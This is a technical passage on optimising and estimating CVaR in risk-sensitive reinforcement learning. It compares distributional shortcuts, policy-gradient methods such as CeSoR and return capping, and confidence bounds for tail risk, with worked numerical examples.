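In the other problem, the planner chooses at the start between a sure 0.01 and the same two-stage lottery, this time with no choice in the second state. The shortcut computes a CVaR of 0.6 from the lottery's full distribution, so it selects the lottery. This is right for static CVaR but wrong for nested CVaR, which values the second state at 0 and therefore the whole lottery at 0.

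The two problems can be combined into one, in which a fair coin toss decides which of them the agent faces. In this combined problem, the shortcut maximizes neither static nor nested CVaR. Its policy has a static CVaR of 0.008, when 0.6 is possible, and a nested CVaR of 0, when 0.01 is possible.

### Lim and Malik's correction

The correction brings back the moving threshold but still stores only one distribution for each state and action. At the start, the program takes the action with the best CVaR and sets the threshold to that action's α-quantile. After each reward it updates the threshold to $(z - r)/\gamma$. From then on, it chooses the action with the smallest average shortfall below the threshold, which it can calculate from the quantiles:

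$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z-\theta_i)_+ .$$

In the first problem above, the correct starting distribution has a 0.1-quantile of 1. In the second state the planner's target is still 1, and the average shortfall from it is 0.2 for the gamble and 0.99 for the sure option, so the planner correctly chooses the gamble.

During training, the program stores the threshold with each observed step and uses it to choose the next action in the update. Lim and Malik prove that this method recovers the best policy if the program already has that policy's distributions, and if the policy is unique and depends only on the current state. They leave open whether training reaches those distributions. Moghimi and Ku also say the result covers a special setting. In general, one distribution per action isn't enough, because what follows an action may depend on the threshold.

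Lim and Malik also tested the correction on a task with three decisions. Each was a choice between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. They found that the safer action becomes the best fixed choice when α falls below about 0.63. In the last state, the shortcut switches to the safer action at about 0.83, so it is too cautious between these two levels. The corrected method had a better CVaR than the shortcut at every level they tested.

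In a second test, the program decided when to exercise stock options. It trained on simulated prices fitted to those of ten large US companies from 2005 to 2015, then was tested on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019. The correction again did better, especially at small α. The simulated test is stronger evidence because the real-price test had only ten episodes per stock, which leaves a single episode in each stock's tail at α = 0.1.

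### Zhou's theorem and Trajectory Q-Learning

Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for a wider class of risk measures. Unless the measure is the mean or a linear function of it, repeating the shortcut's update is not guaranteed to converge to the best value. In their two-gamble game, an agent using the shortcut for CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the sure loss twice and ends with −10, although 79 is possible.

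The proof of non-convergence relies on ties. If the sure loss is 10 instead of 5, the two options at the last step have the same CVaR, −10. But the CVaR of gambling at the first step is 79 if the program breaks the tie in favour of the second gamble, and −20 otherwise. A program that breaks ties at random will keep switching between these values. A fixed rule for ties would prevent this here, so the more serious finding for practice is that the shortcut can converge to a bad policy. Still, a neural network's estimates fluctuate, which can cause similar switching between two nearly equal actions.

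Their alternative, Trajectory Q-Learning, estimates the distribution of the whole run's return for each history of states and actions, and picks the action whose distribution has the best risk measure. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs forward, encodes the history. The history leaves out the rewards, so earlier outcomes remain uncertain and affect the choice. After the first gamble, the estimated distribution still includes both a win and a loss from it, and the program correctly chooses to gamble again.

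This design limits the claim of optimality in two ways. First, the policy can't react to a reward it has just received. At α = 0.15, the best policy for the two-gamble game takes the sure option only after a win, so the method can't find it. Second, the theory assumes that actions lead to predictable states and only the rewards are random. In Lim and Malik's first problem, the next state is random, and reaching the second state means the run has earned nothing so far. The same rule would then choose the sure 0.01, as the shortcut does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave random transitions to future work. They also show that value iteration, a standard way of computing the values, may not converge for their method.

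The test of Trajectory Q-Learning used a small grid where each move has a reward of −2. Yellow squares give 100 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, blue squares always give 20, and orange squares give −100. A single yellow square has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1, so blue looks better. But three yellow squares together have a CVaR of about 84, compared with 60 for three blue ones. The shortcut settled on the blue squares, Lim and Malik's correction did slightly better, and Trajectory Q-Learning had the highest CVaR.

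In a second experiment, a car had to climb a hill while receiving random penalties that depended on how hard it accelerated. Trajectory Q-Learning clearly outperformed the shortcut when the penalties were large, but the two methods performed more similarly when the penalties were small. The shortcut had no memory of earlier steps, so the recurrent network may account for some of the difference.

### Errors in the learned distribution

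All the failures so far occur even when the learned distributions are perfect. Adding quantiles or training for longer only brings the program closer to the shortcut's policy. Real programs also make approximation errors, which can occur even if the rule for choosing actions is correct.

One cause is having too few quantiles. With five, the lowest level is 0.1, and all five quantiles of route A are 100. The disaster has disappeared, and the planner takes A. With ten, the lowest level is exactly 0.05, where any value from −400 to 100 satisfies the update. In general, if the returns span a range $R$, even perfectly learned quantiles can misstate the CVaR by up to

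$$\frac{R}{2\alpha N}.$$

Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles for Atari video games, the lowest of which is at the 0.25% level. The part of the distribution below that level makes up 2.5% of the worst 10% of returns (α = 0.1) but 25% of the worst 1% (α = 0.01). A disaster with a probability below 0.25% can be missing from the learned distribution, however large it is.

The same paper smooths the loss by using squared errors when the target is within 1 of the estimate. This improved the Atari scores, but within that range the outputs are no longer quantiles, and the size of the error depends on the unit of reward. If route A's rewards are measured in thousands, it pays 0.1 or −0.4. With 20 outputs, the lowest settles near −0.24 instead of −0.4, so the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −240 in the original units, when the true value is −400.

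Quantile estimates can also cross, because nothing in the original network forces the estimate at level 0.15 to be below the one at 0.25. Suppose a network has ten outputs, and those for the three lowest levels are 50, 40 and −100, in order of level. At α = 0.2, averaging the first two gives 45, while sorting all ten by value and averaging the lowest two gives at most −30. Averaging by level can never give a lower result than averaging after sorting, so when the two differ, crossing makes the action look safer. Some later networks prevent crossing, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* cites one that uses non-crossing quantile regression.

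The lowest quantiles are also slow to learn, because each update moves an estimate by at most the step size, no matter how bad the outcome was. For route A, with 20 quantiles, a step size of 0.1 and estimates that start at 100, the lowest estimate falls by an average of 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.025) = 0.0025 per run, so it needs about 200,000 runs to reach −400. A larger step size speeds this up but makes the estimate noisier. Until the lowest estimate reaches −400, the reported CVaR is too high. Because the program picks the action with the highest estimated CVaR, it tends to favour actions whose tails it has not yet learned.

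### Convergence and training budgets

Recent guarantees for other algorithms don't extend to the shortcut. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, estimate the distribution of returns for a fixed policy and then adjust the policy to improve the static CVaR from the start of the run. They represent the distribution with a fixed set of possible returns, as C51 does. They prove that their algorithm gets arbitrarily close to a stationary point (a policy that no small adjustment improves) in finite time, even with approximate estimates of the distributions. In a grid world with a cliff, it found the best policy with far fewer samples than a method that learns directly from sampled runs.

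A stationary point can still be a bad policy. In Lim and Malik's first problem, let $q$ be the probability of gambling in the second state. The CVaR falls as $0.01 - 0.004q$ until $q$ reaches 0.625, then rises towards 0.6. A program that starts at $q = 0.5$ therefore learns to gamble less and ends up with the shortcut's policy.

According to Muni and colleagues, two other recent methods aim at static CVaR. One, from 2026, updates whole distributions but still gives the program a signal only at the end of the run. The other tracks a tail value and a tail probability, and works only for runs of fixed length.

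*Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) measures error under limited training budgets, though for nested CVaR with values stored in a table. The program estimates a threshold and a value for each action at the same time. When it averages the worst 20% of losses, an error of 1 in the threshold can become an error of 4 in the target for the value. In a Bitcoin trading task with 20 random seeds and 856,000 sampled steps, adjusting the step sizes and the allocation of samples during training reduced the average mismatch in the nested CVaR equation from 1.22 to 0.19. A program with fixed settings can therefore be far from its own objective when the budget runs out, but the result doesn't show how large the error would be in a quantile network.

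### The case for the shortcut

*Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) defends a version that picks the action with the highest weighted average of mean and CVaR. Théate and Ernst's stated goal is to maximise the mean while limiting the probability of a very low return. They concede that their rule doesn't exactly optimise this, but call it "a relevant step towards risk-sensitive RL". The rule is simple, works with any distributional algorithm, and lets people inspect the distribution behind each decision.

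It is less clear whether the shortcut makes behaviour safer. In the 2018 paper, Dabney and colleagues tried it on six Atari games. With α = 0.1, it raised scores in two games, Asterix and Assault, and lowered them in two others. They suggest that caution may simply keep the player alive longer. But these are average scores, so they don't show whether the worst playthroughs improved.

Lim and Malik measured the tail of the returns in Asterix, using three training runs at α = 0.25. The shortcut's returns were less spread out than those of a program that maximised the mean, but both their mean and their CVaR were worse, so a narrower spread is poor evidence of safety. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since Lim and Malik discounted later rewards and stopped training after 30 million steps.

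*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) cites two methods with better results in robotics. One coped better with noise in a simulated robot's movements, and the other outperformed the methods it was compared with on real grasping data. However, the first adjusted its policy directly, and the second was compared with methods that didn't learn distributions. Learning distributions can help even a program that chooses actions by their mean return. In the 2017 paper by Dabney and colleagues, it raised the median Atari score from 79% to 211% of the human level.

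The shortcut can also make the planner take too much risk. Suppose a tenth of runs lose 300 whatever the planner does. In the rest, the planner chooses between a sure 40 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.99 and loses 400 with probability 0.01. At α = 0.1 the gamble has a CVaR of 50, which is higher than the sure 40, so a planner using the shortcut gambles. The CVaR of the whole run is then −309, compared with −300 for the sure option.

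A designer who wants to keep choosing actions separately in each state can use the entropic risk measure instead of CVaR, because choosing this way gives an optimal policy for that measure when there is no discounting.

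## Learning directly from the worst sampled runs

A program can also improve a policy without learning a distribution of returns for each action. It runs the policy many times and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the worst runs less likely. This is a policy gradient method, and its objective is static CVaR because it ranks runs by their total return. The worst runs often show only what to avoid, not what to do instead, so learning can stop early, and the resulting policy's failure to learn may look like caution.

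### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient that most of these methods use. Let $f$ be the probability density of the return under a policy with parameters θ, and let $q$ be its VaR at level α. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q} x\,f(x;\theta)\,dx .$$

A change in θ alters the density inside the tail and also moves the edge $q$, so the derivative has two terms:

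$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\int_{-\infty}^{q} x\,\nabla f\,dx + q\,f(q)\,\nabla q\Big).$$

The tail always has probability α, so $\int_{-\infty}^{q}\nabla f\,dx + f(q)\nabla q = 0$. Using this to replace the second term gives

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q}(x-q)\,\nabla f\,dx .$$

The program can estimate this from sampled runs. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The gradient is therefore

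$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = E\Big[(X-q)\sum_t \nabla\log \pi_\theta(a_t)\;\Big|\;X\le q\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$. The program doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, one update works like this:

1. Run the current policy 1,000 times and record each total return.
2. Sort the returns and take the fiftieth lowest as the estimate of $q$.
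3. Discard the 950 runs above it.
4. Weight each remaining run by its return minus $q$. If $q$ is −100, a run that returned −400 gets a weight of −300.
5. Change the parameters so that the actions in these runs become less likely, in proportion to the weights.

The run at the quantile has a weight of zero, so at most 49 runs affect the update. No weight is positive, so the program never reinforces a good run directly. Other actions become more likely only because the actions in bad runs become less likely.

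Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs without subtracting $q$ gives the wrong gradient for CVaR. When the objective is the mean, one can subtract any constant, or none, without changing the expected gradient. For CVaR, the cutoff that defines the worst runs moves as the policy changes, and only subtracting $q$ accounts for this. Tamar and colleagues illustrate the error with normally distributed returns with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is always 1. Without the subtraction, the formula gives about 1 − 0.8θ, which is −7 at θ = 10, so the program would make the returns worse. (Their appendix has the sign of the second term reversed, but the conclusion stands.) When returns are positive, each bad run contributes an update that makes that run more likely.

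Estimating $q$ from the same runs introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ runs. Tamar and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum if returns are continuous and the number of runs per update keeps growing, even very slowly.

They tested it on the video game Tetris with 1,000 runs per update and α = 0.05. They changed the scoring so that clearing four lines at once scored 16 points and clearing one line scored 1, which rewards building up the board and waiting. The CVaR policy had a lower mean score and a higher CVaR than the policy trained with the ordinary policy gradient. It also avoided deep wells, the narrow gaps that score highly when filled but raise the height of the board.

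The most obvious problem is that this method discards most of its data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on learning under safety limits, gives the effective sample size of a CVaR estimate as $\alpha N$, where α is the tail share and $N$ is the number of runs. At α = 0.05 a program needs about 20 times as many runs as one that uses them all, and at α = 0.01 about 100 times as many. More computing power can make up for this, but it doesn't solve the next two problems.

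### When all the worst runs score the same

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test called the Guarded Maze, in which the shortest route has the best mean return and a longer one has the best CVaR. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points. A run that neither reaches the target nor meets the guard scores −32.

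Suppose the program samples ten runs at α = 0.2, with these returns:

−60, −32, −32, −32, −32, −32, 2, 2, 10, 10

The estimated quantile is the second lowest return, −32. Only the run at −60, which met the guard, has a weight other than zero (−28). The update makes the short route less likely, as it should. Now suppose no run in the next batch meets the guard:

−32, −32, −32, −32, −32, −32, 2, 2, 2, 10

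The quantile is still −32, and both runs in the tail have a weight of zero, so the policy doesn't change even though four runs reached the target. A program that maximised the mean would learn from this batch, because the three runs that scored 2 on the long route are 19.6 above the average.

Sampling more runs wouldn't help, because the true gradient is zero as well. If the share of failed runs falls from 60% to 40%, the worst fifth still scores −32. The CVaR starts to rise only when fewer than 20% of runs fail.

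Tamar and colleagues noticed that their theory doesn't cover discrete returns, but thought this mattered little in practice because one can add a tiny amount of smooth noise to the return. In a flat tail, however, the gradient is then only as large as the noise. They may have seen no problem because their Tetris program started from a policy already partly trained with the ordinary policy gradient.

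### Blindness to success

Even without a flat tail, the program learns nothing from its good runs, because they never enter the worst α share. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. The program can still improve by learning to avoid the worst tail runs, as long as some are worse than others, but it stops learning when the tail is flat.

The maze experiment applied the plain CVaR gradient with 400 runs per update and α = 0.05, so each update learned from only the worst 20 runs. At the start, about 70% of runs took the short route and 10% the long one. The policy learned to avoid the guard, and by about the fifteenth update up to half of the runs took the long route, but none of these was ever among the worst 20. After about ten updates, the worst 20 runs in most batches all scored exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. The policy then drifted on the momentum of earlier updates,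 and by the thirtieth update about 90% of runs reached neither the target nor the guard.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that chance is unlikely to end such a stall. Suppose the worst β share of a policy's returns are all equal, with β larger than α. The probability that any of the next $n$ updates sees beyond this flat stretch is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

The program can learn from runs above the flat value only if they make up at least a share 1 − α of a batch, when on average they make up only 1 − β. With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and 400 runs per update, the probability that this happens even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. A larger batch lowers the bound further, because its quantile is closer to the true one. The bound is weak when β is only slightly above α, and the program may well escape the flat region in that case.

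The proof assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, so it doesn't cover optimisers with momentum. In the maze, the program still failed with momentum. Starting from a policy trained for the mean didn't help either, because it led to the short route.

### Gradual caution and dangerous conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts training with a risk level of 1, which includes every run, and lowers it steadily to α over the first 80% of the updates. The early data therefore include the good runs on the long route. A separate sampler learns which conditions lead to bad returns and produces them more often. In the maze, it raises the probability of a guard and the size of the payment. The program weights each run to correct for how often the sampler chose that run's conditions, and it takes a fifth of the runs from the original conditions in case the dangers change.

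In the maze, the program learned the long route only when it used both the gradual α and the sampler. With only the gradual α, it learned the short route, because by the time it became cautious it no longer tried the long one. With only the sampler, it stalled like the plain method.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds, and that car braked hard in about 4% of runs. At α = 0.01, CeSoR cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with the policy trained for the mean. The policy trained with the plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than the one trained for the mean.

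In a third test, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, and demand peaked suddenly about once in 72 runs. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than that of the policy trained for the mean and 17% lower than that of the plain CVaR gradient. Its average cost was 7% higher than that of the policy trained for the mean and 33% lower than that of the plain CVaR gradient.

CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator, sometimes possible in the real world (for example, by collecting more driving data at dangerous hours), and impossible if the program can only observe what happens. In the last fifth of training, the objective is the original CVaR, and the convergence proof for the plain gradient carries over. But the experiments limited the correction weights to between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler makes a condition 20 times as common as it should be, the correct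 weight is 1/20. The limit raises it to 1/5, so that condition counts four times as much as it should.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution often matters in only a few situations. A driver on an empty road can behave like someone who cares only about the average. Their policy therefore mixes two others:

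$$\pi(a\mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s).$$

The program trains the risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ on all the runs so far, and uses the CVaR gradient to adjust $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$. The risk-neutral policy raises the worst returns so that they are no longer all equal, which makes the CVaR gradient nonzero.

In a smaller version of the maze, at α = 0.1, the mixture learned the safe route while the plain CVaR gradient failed. The mixture put a high weight on $\pi'$ only near the start, where the two routes divide. The test favoured the mixture, because the program was given the best risk-neutral policy and did not have to learn it. In a simulated lunar lander, where landing on the right added a large random reward with mean zero, the mixture's average return was about as high as that of a method that maximises average return, and the mixture landed on the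 left more often.

It also learned to run away from a region with noisy rewards in two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, while the plain method stayed near the starting point. This result is hard to interpret. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* leaves these tasks out because a policy can get a high return in them by wandering near the start, so it is unclear what cautious behaviour would look like.

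The objective is still CVaR, and the mixture can represent any policy by setting $w$ to 1, but the risk-neutral part may steer the search towards the wrong policy. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) added 70 to the average reward for landing on the right, so that the cautious and risk-neutral policies behaved in opposite ways. The mixture then converged to the risk-neutral policy.

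### Capping the return

Return capping keeps every run but counts any return above a cap $C$ as $C$, and the program maximises the ordinary average of the capped returns. Since

$$\min(X, C) = C - (C - X)_+ ,$$

maximising this average is the same as minimising the expected shortfall below $C$. This is the inner problem of Bäuerle and Ott's threshold method, solved here with a policy gradient. Mead and colleagues prove that if $C$ is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best CVaR.

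In the second batch above, capping returns at −10 gives six returns of −32 and four of −10. Each run that reaches the target now scores 22 more than one that doesn't, so the gradient is no longer zero. The program also rewards progress at each step, as Muni and colleagues' planner does.

The right cap is unknown, so the program moves it gradually towards the VaR of the current policy. By itself this would bring back the stall, since the VaR of a stalled policy is −32 and a cap of −32 makes every run in the batch equal. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the cap, usually slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum because it can't exceed the VaR of the best policy. Setting the minimum slightly higher assumes that the best policy's VaR is at least that high, which is a mild assumption if the task is worth doing. The objective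 is exactly CVaR only when the cap reaches the right value. The cap can also settle at a wrong value if the best policy for that cap has a VaR equal to it, as happens with Moghimi and Ku's alternation.

Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the plain gradient and with a stronger baseline, CVaR-PPO. CVaR-PPO applies PPO, a standard policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy, to the worst α share of runs. It compares these runs with an estimate learned from the tail instead of the quantile, so by Tamar and colleagues' argument it doesn't follow the exact CVaR gradient.

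Each method was trained six times on a version of the Guarded Maze at α = 0.05. Return capping found the best CVaR policy every time. CVaR-PPO found it twice, found the risk-neutral policy once and never learned to reach the target in the other three runs. The plain gradient failed to reach the target in all six. In a simpler maze at α = 0.2, CVaR-PPO always succeeded but needed about twice as many steps as return capping. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the plain gradient produced a policy that bet almost nothing and had a CVaR near zero, while return capping found a better policy.

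In both mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value gave worse results than setting it low, because the program settled on the short route before it had explored the long one. In the lunar lander, the do-nothing minimum didn't work reliably, so Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 simulation steps to learn.

### Adding quantile gradients

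With the VaR term that *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* adds, the program maximises

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] + \omega\,E_{\beta}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta[X]\big],$$

where β is a random level between 0 and α. Both terms have the same value for any given policy, so the addition changes only how the program estimates the gradient.

For the VaR term, a network uses every run to learn the quantiles of the return from each state. The program draws a starting level for each run and updates it after every reward, based on the return still needed to reach the run's target. It then makes an action more likely if the outcome was above the quantile and less likely if it was below. At a level of 0.05, the weight is 0.05 for outcomes above the quantile and −0.95 for those below. Outcomes above the quantile have a small weight but are common, so good runs now contribute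 to learning.

This method needs no control over the simulator and doesn't assume that caution matters in only a few states. The VaR term may not converge, but the program can reduce ω to zero during training, so that training ends with the plain CVaR gradient and its guarantees.

In the tests, the program updated its policy after every 20 runs, and each method trained ten times. In a maze at α = 0.1, the new method quickly and consistently learned the safe route. Return capping reached high returns but didn't always choose the safe route. The plain gradient failed, as did predictive CVaR, a method that weights each reward by the estimated chance that the run will end in the tail. In the lunar lander at α = 0.2, only the new method came close to landing on the left every time, and it had the highest CVaR. It also had a high CVaR when balancing a pendulum, where the plain gradient learned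 slowly but avoided the noisy region.

These comparisons probably overstate the advantage. With 20 runs and α = 0.1, the quantile is the second lowest return, so the plain gradient learns from a single run per update. In the maze, return capping used the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues found worked badly in their own mazes.

### Policies that see only the current state

The best policy for static CVaR may depend on the reward accumulated so far. The CVaR gradient allows the policy to take the history as an input, and Mead and colleagues add the running total of rewards to the state. Both *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* and Tamar and colleagues train policies that depend only on the current state, because these are simpler and often work well.

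An agent that can't see its past losses can have a much worse CVaR. Suppose the first step loses 100 in a tenth of runs, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 with probability 0.2. At α = 0.1, the best policy gambles only after a loss. The worst tenth of runs then consists of 2% at −200 and 8% at 0, so the CVaR is −40. If the agent can't see whether it has lost, always taking the sure 0 gives a CVaR of −100 and always gambling gives −120. Randomising gives a value in between, so the best it can achieve is −100.

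The benchmarks in this area rarely show this loss. In the mazes the best policy is a fixed route, and in the lunar lander it always lands on the left. In the betting game, the state already includes the player's token count, which equals the reward so far plus a constant.

### When a stalled policy looks cautious

Greenberg and colleagues report these scores for the Guarded Maze, including a version of the shortcut that chooses actions from learned distributions.

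| Method | Mean return | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Plain CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Shortcut, used in training and testing | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The policy trained with the CVaR gradient never reaches the target. But it halves the tail loss and gives up some of the mean, as people expect from a cautious policy, so someone who saw only the first two rows could easily conclude that the gradient had worked. CeSoR's policy is much better on both measures.

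The stalled policy looks good partly because the maze stops penalizing steps after the 32nd. Mead and colleagues removed this limit in their version, so a run that never reaches the target scores about −160, clearly worse than the short route's CVaR of −54. Many real tasks are more like the original maze, because a robot that stays parked loses only a limited amount.

During training, the simplest check is to count the sampled runs that fall strictly below the estimated quantile. If there are none, the CVaR gradient is zero and the policy has stopped learning from its tail, even if its score looks stable. It also helps to compare the policy with one that does nothing, and to train more than once. In a route-planning task for an autonomous vehicle, two of Mead and colleagues' eight CVaR-PPO training runs never learned to reach the goal, while the other six did about as well as return capping.

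## Errors from scarce tail data and wrong models

A planner can maximise CVaR correctly and still be wrong about the risk. The calculation starts from sampled runs or from a model, and either can miss the events that matter most. Suppose a policy returns 100, except once in 1,000 runs on average, when it returns −10,000. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is

$$\frac{0.001 \times (-10{,}000) + 0.009 \times 100}{0.01} = -910.$$

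A test of 500 runs contains no disaster with probability $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. Every run then returns 100, and the estimated CVaR is 100.

### The usual estimate

The usual estimate is the average of the worst $n\alpha$ of $n$ sampled returns, which is the worst five runs here. An equivalent formula is

$$\widehat{C} = \max_z\Big(z - \frac{1}{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z - X_i)_+\Big).$$

One disaster among the 500 runs gives an estimate of −1,920, and two give −3,940. A test of this size therefore can't produce an estimate close to the true value of −910. The estimate is 1,010 too high in 61% of tests and at least 1,010 too low in the rest. These errors almost cancel when averaged over many tests, but someone who runs only one test still gets a large error.

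In general, the estimate has an optimistic bias. With the target $z$ fixed at the true VaR, the expression in brackets would equal the true CVaR on average. But the formula uses the $z$ that maximizes the expression for each sample, which can only raise the result. With 100 runs per test, the estimate is the worst return. It averages about −862, which is 48 above the true CVaR, and it is 100 in nine tests out of ten.

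It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, and about 100,000 to bring the standard deviation of the estimate down to 100. In *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) look for alternatives to the usual estimate because tail data is scarce at extreme risk levels.

### Confidence bounds

If returns can't fall below some known limit, one can calculate how low the CVaR might be given the sample. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that large errors become exponentially unlikely as $n$ grows. Let $R$ be the difference between the best and worst possible returns. For rewards, Brown's bound against optimistic errors is

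$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] \ge \widehat{C} - R\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as many for the same margin. The margin is also proportional to $R$, so a conceivable catastrophe widens it even if no run has ever ended that way.

Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution. One can meet this condition by adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to the returns, which changes the CVaR by no more than the size of the noise. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, give a bound that needs no such step. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows that it has a simple interpretation as the CVaR of an altered distribution. Take a share

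$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the sampled runs, starting with the best, and replace their returns with the worst possible return. The CVaR of this altered sample is a lower bound on the true CVaR, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose 100,000 runs contain 100 disasters, and δ = 0.05. Then ε is about 0.0039, and the share of disasters in the altered sample rises from 0.001 to 0.0049. The bound is

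$$\frac{0.00487 \times (-10{,}000) + 0.00513 \times 100}{0.01} \approx -4{,}819.$$

With 500 runs, ε is about 0.055. This is more than α, so the whole tail of the altered sample consists of disasters and the bound is −10,000, which we already knew before the test. The bound is uninformative until there are about 15,000 runs.

The margin in this bound grows as $1/\alpha$, compared with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ in Brown's, so this bound tends to be worse at small $\alpha$. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the best possible return. The published paper reversed this, claiming that the bound on a loss didn't depend on the largest possible loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected the statement. The mistake matters because a reader could have concluded that they didn't need to know how bad a disaster might be, when the bound requires that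 information.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a later bound that replaces the range under the square root with a smaller quantity, the CVaR itself (for losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1). The unknown CVaR then appears on both sides of the inequality, but one can solve for it. The table gives all three bounds at 95% confidence, assuming exactly one in every 1,000 sampled runs is a disaster. The true CVaR is −910.

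| Runs | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Brown | *PAC-Bayesian Bound* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10,000 | −5,480 | −3,058 |
| 100,000 | −4,819 | −2,355 | −1,331 |
| 1,000,000 | −2,146 | −1,367 | −1,026 |

A tester who knows that −10,000 is the only bad outcome can conclude more from 500 clean runs. The tester can then rule out disaster probabilities above about 0.006 with 95% confidence. At a probability of 0.006, the CVaR is about −5,900, so even with this knowledge, the test only supports the claim that the CVaR is above that value.

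### Heavy tails

These bounds require a limit on how bad the worst return can be. In reinforcement learning a limit usually exists, because rewards are bounded and episodes end, but it can be so extreme that the bounds are useless. Financial and insurance losses may have no practical limit.

In *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, Bartl and Eckstein (2024) drew 3,250 simulated losses from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, estimated the CVaR at α = 0.1, and repeated this a million times. The true value is about 5.2, but the largest estimate was 99, and 1.4% of the estimates were wrong by more than 1. For this distribution, the probability of a large error falls only slightly faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, whereas for light-tailed losses it falls exponentially with $n$.

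To reduce these errors, they split the data into blocks, estimate the CVaR in each block, and clip the overall estimate to lie between two of the middle block estimates. In the simulation, this cut the share of errors above 1 to about 0.16%, and the largest estimate was 7.8.

But clipping is risky when rare disasters are the whole reason for the test. In the missed-disaster example, with the block size from the paper's simulation (250), about 78% of blocks contain no disaster. The middle block estimates are therefore 100, which makes the final answer 100 even with a million runs. The paper's theorem avoids this by requiring larger blocks at small α. With the paper's constants, a block needs at least 40,000 runs at α = 0.01.

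Troop and colleagues instead extrapolate by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme outcomes, to all losses above a moderate threshold and calculating the CVaR from the curve. A high threshold leaves little data to fit, while a low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the curve, so they estimate the resulting bias and correct for it. This method is useful if disasters are larger versions of ordinary bad outcomes, but it can't help with 500 identical returns of 100, which contain no information about a crash.

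Both approaches require that the tail not be too heavy. Troop and colleagues point out that if the mean loss is infinite, so is the CVaR. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) gives a guarantee for heavy tails using an estimate that truncates extreme values, but the guarantee also requires a bound on one of the distribution's moments.

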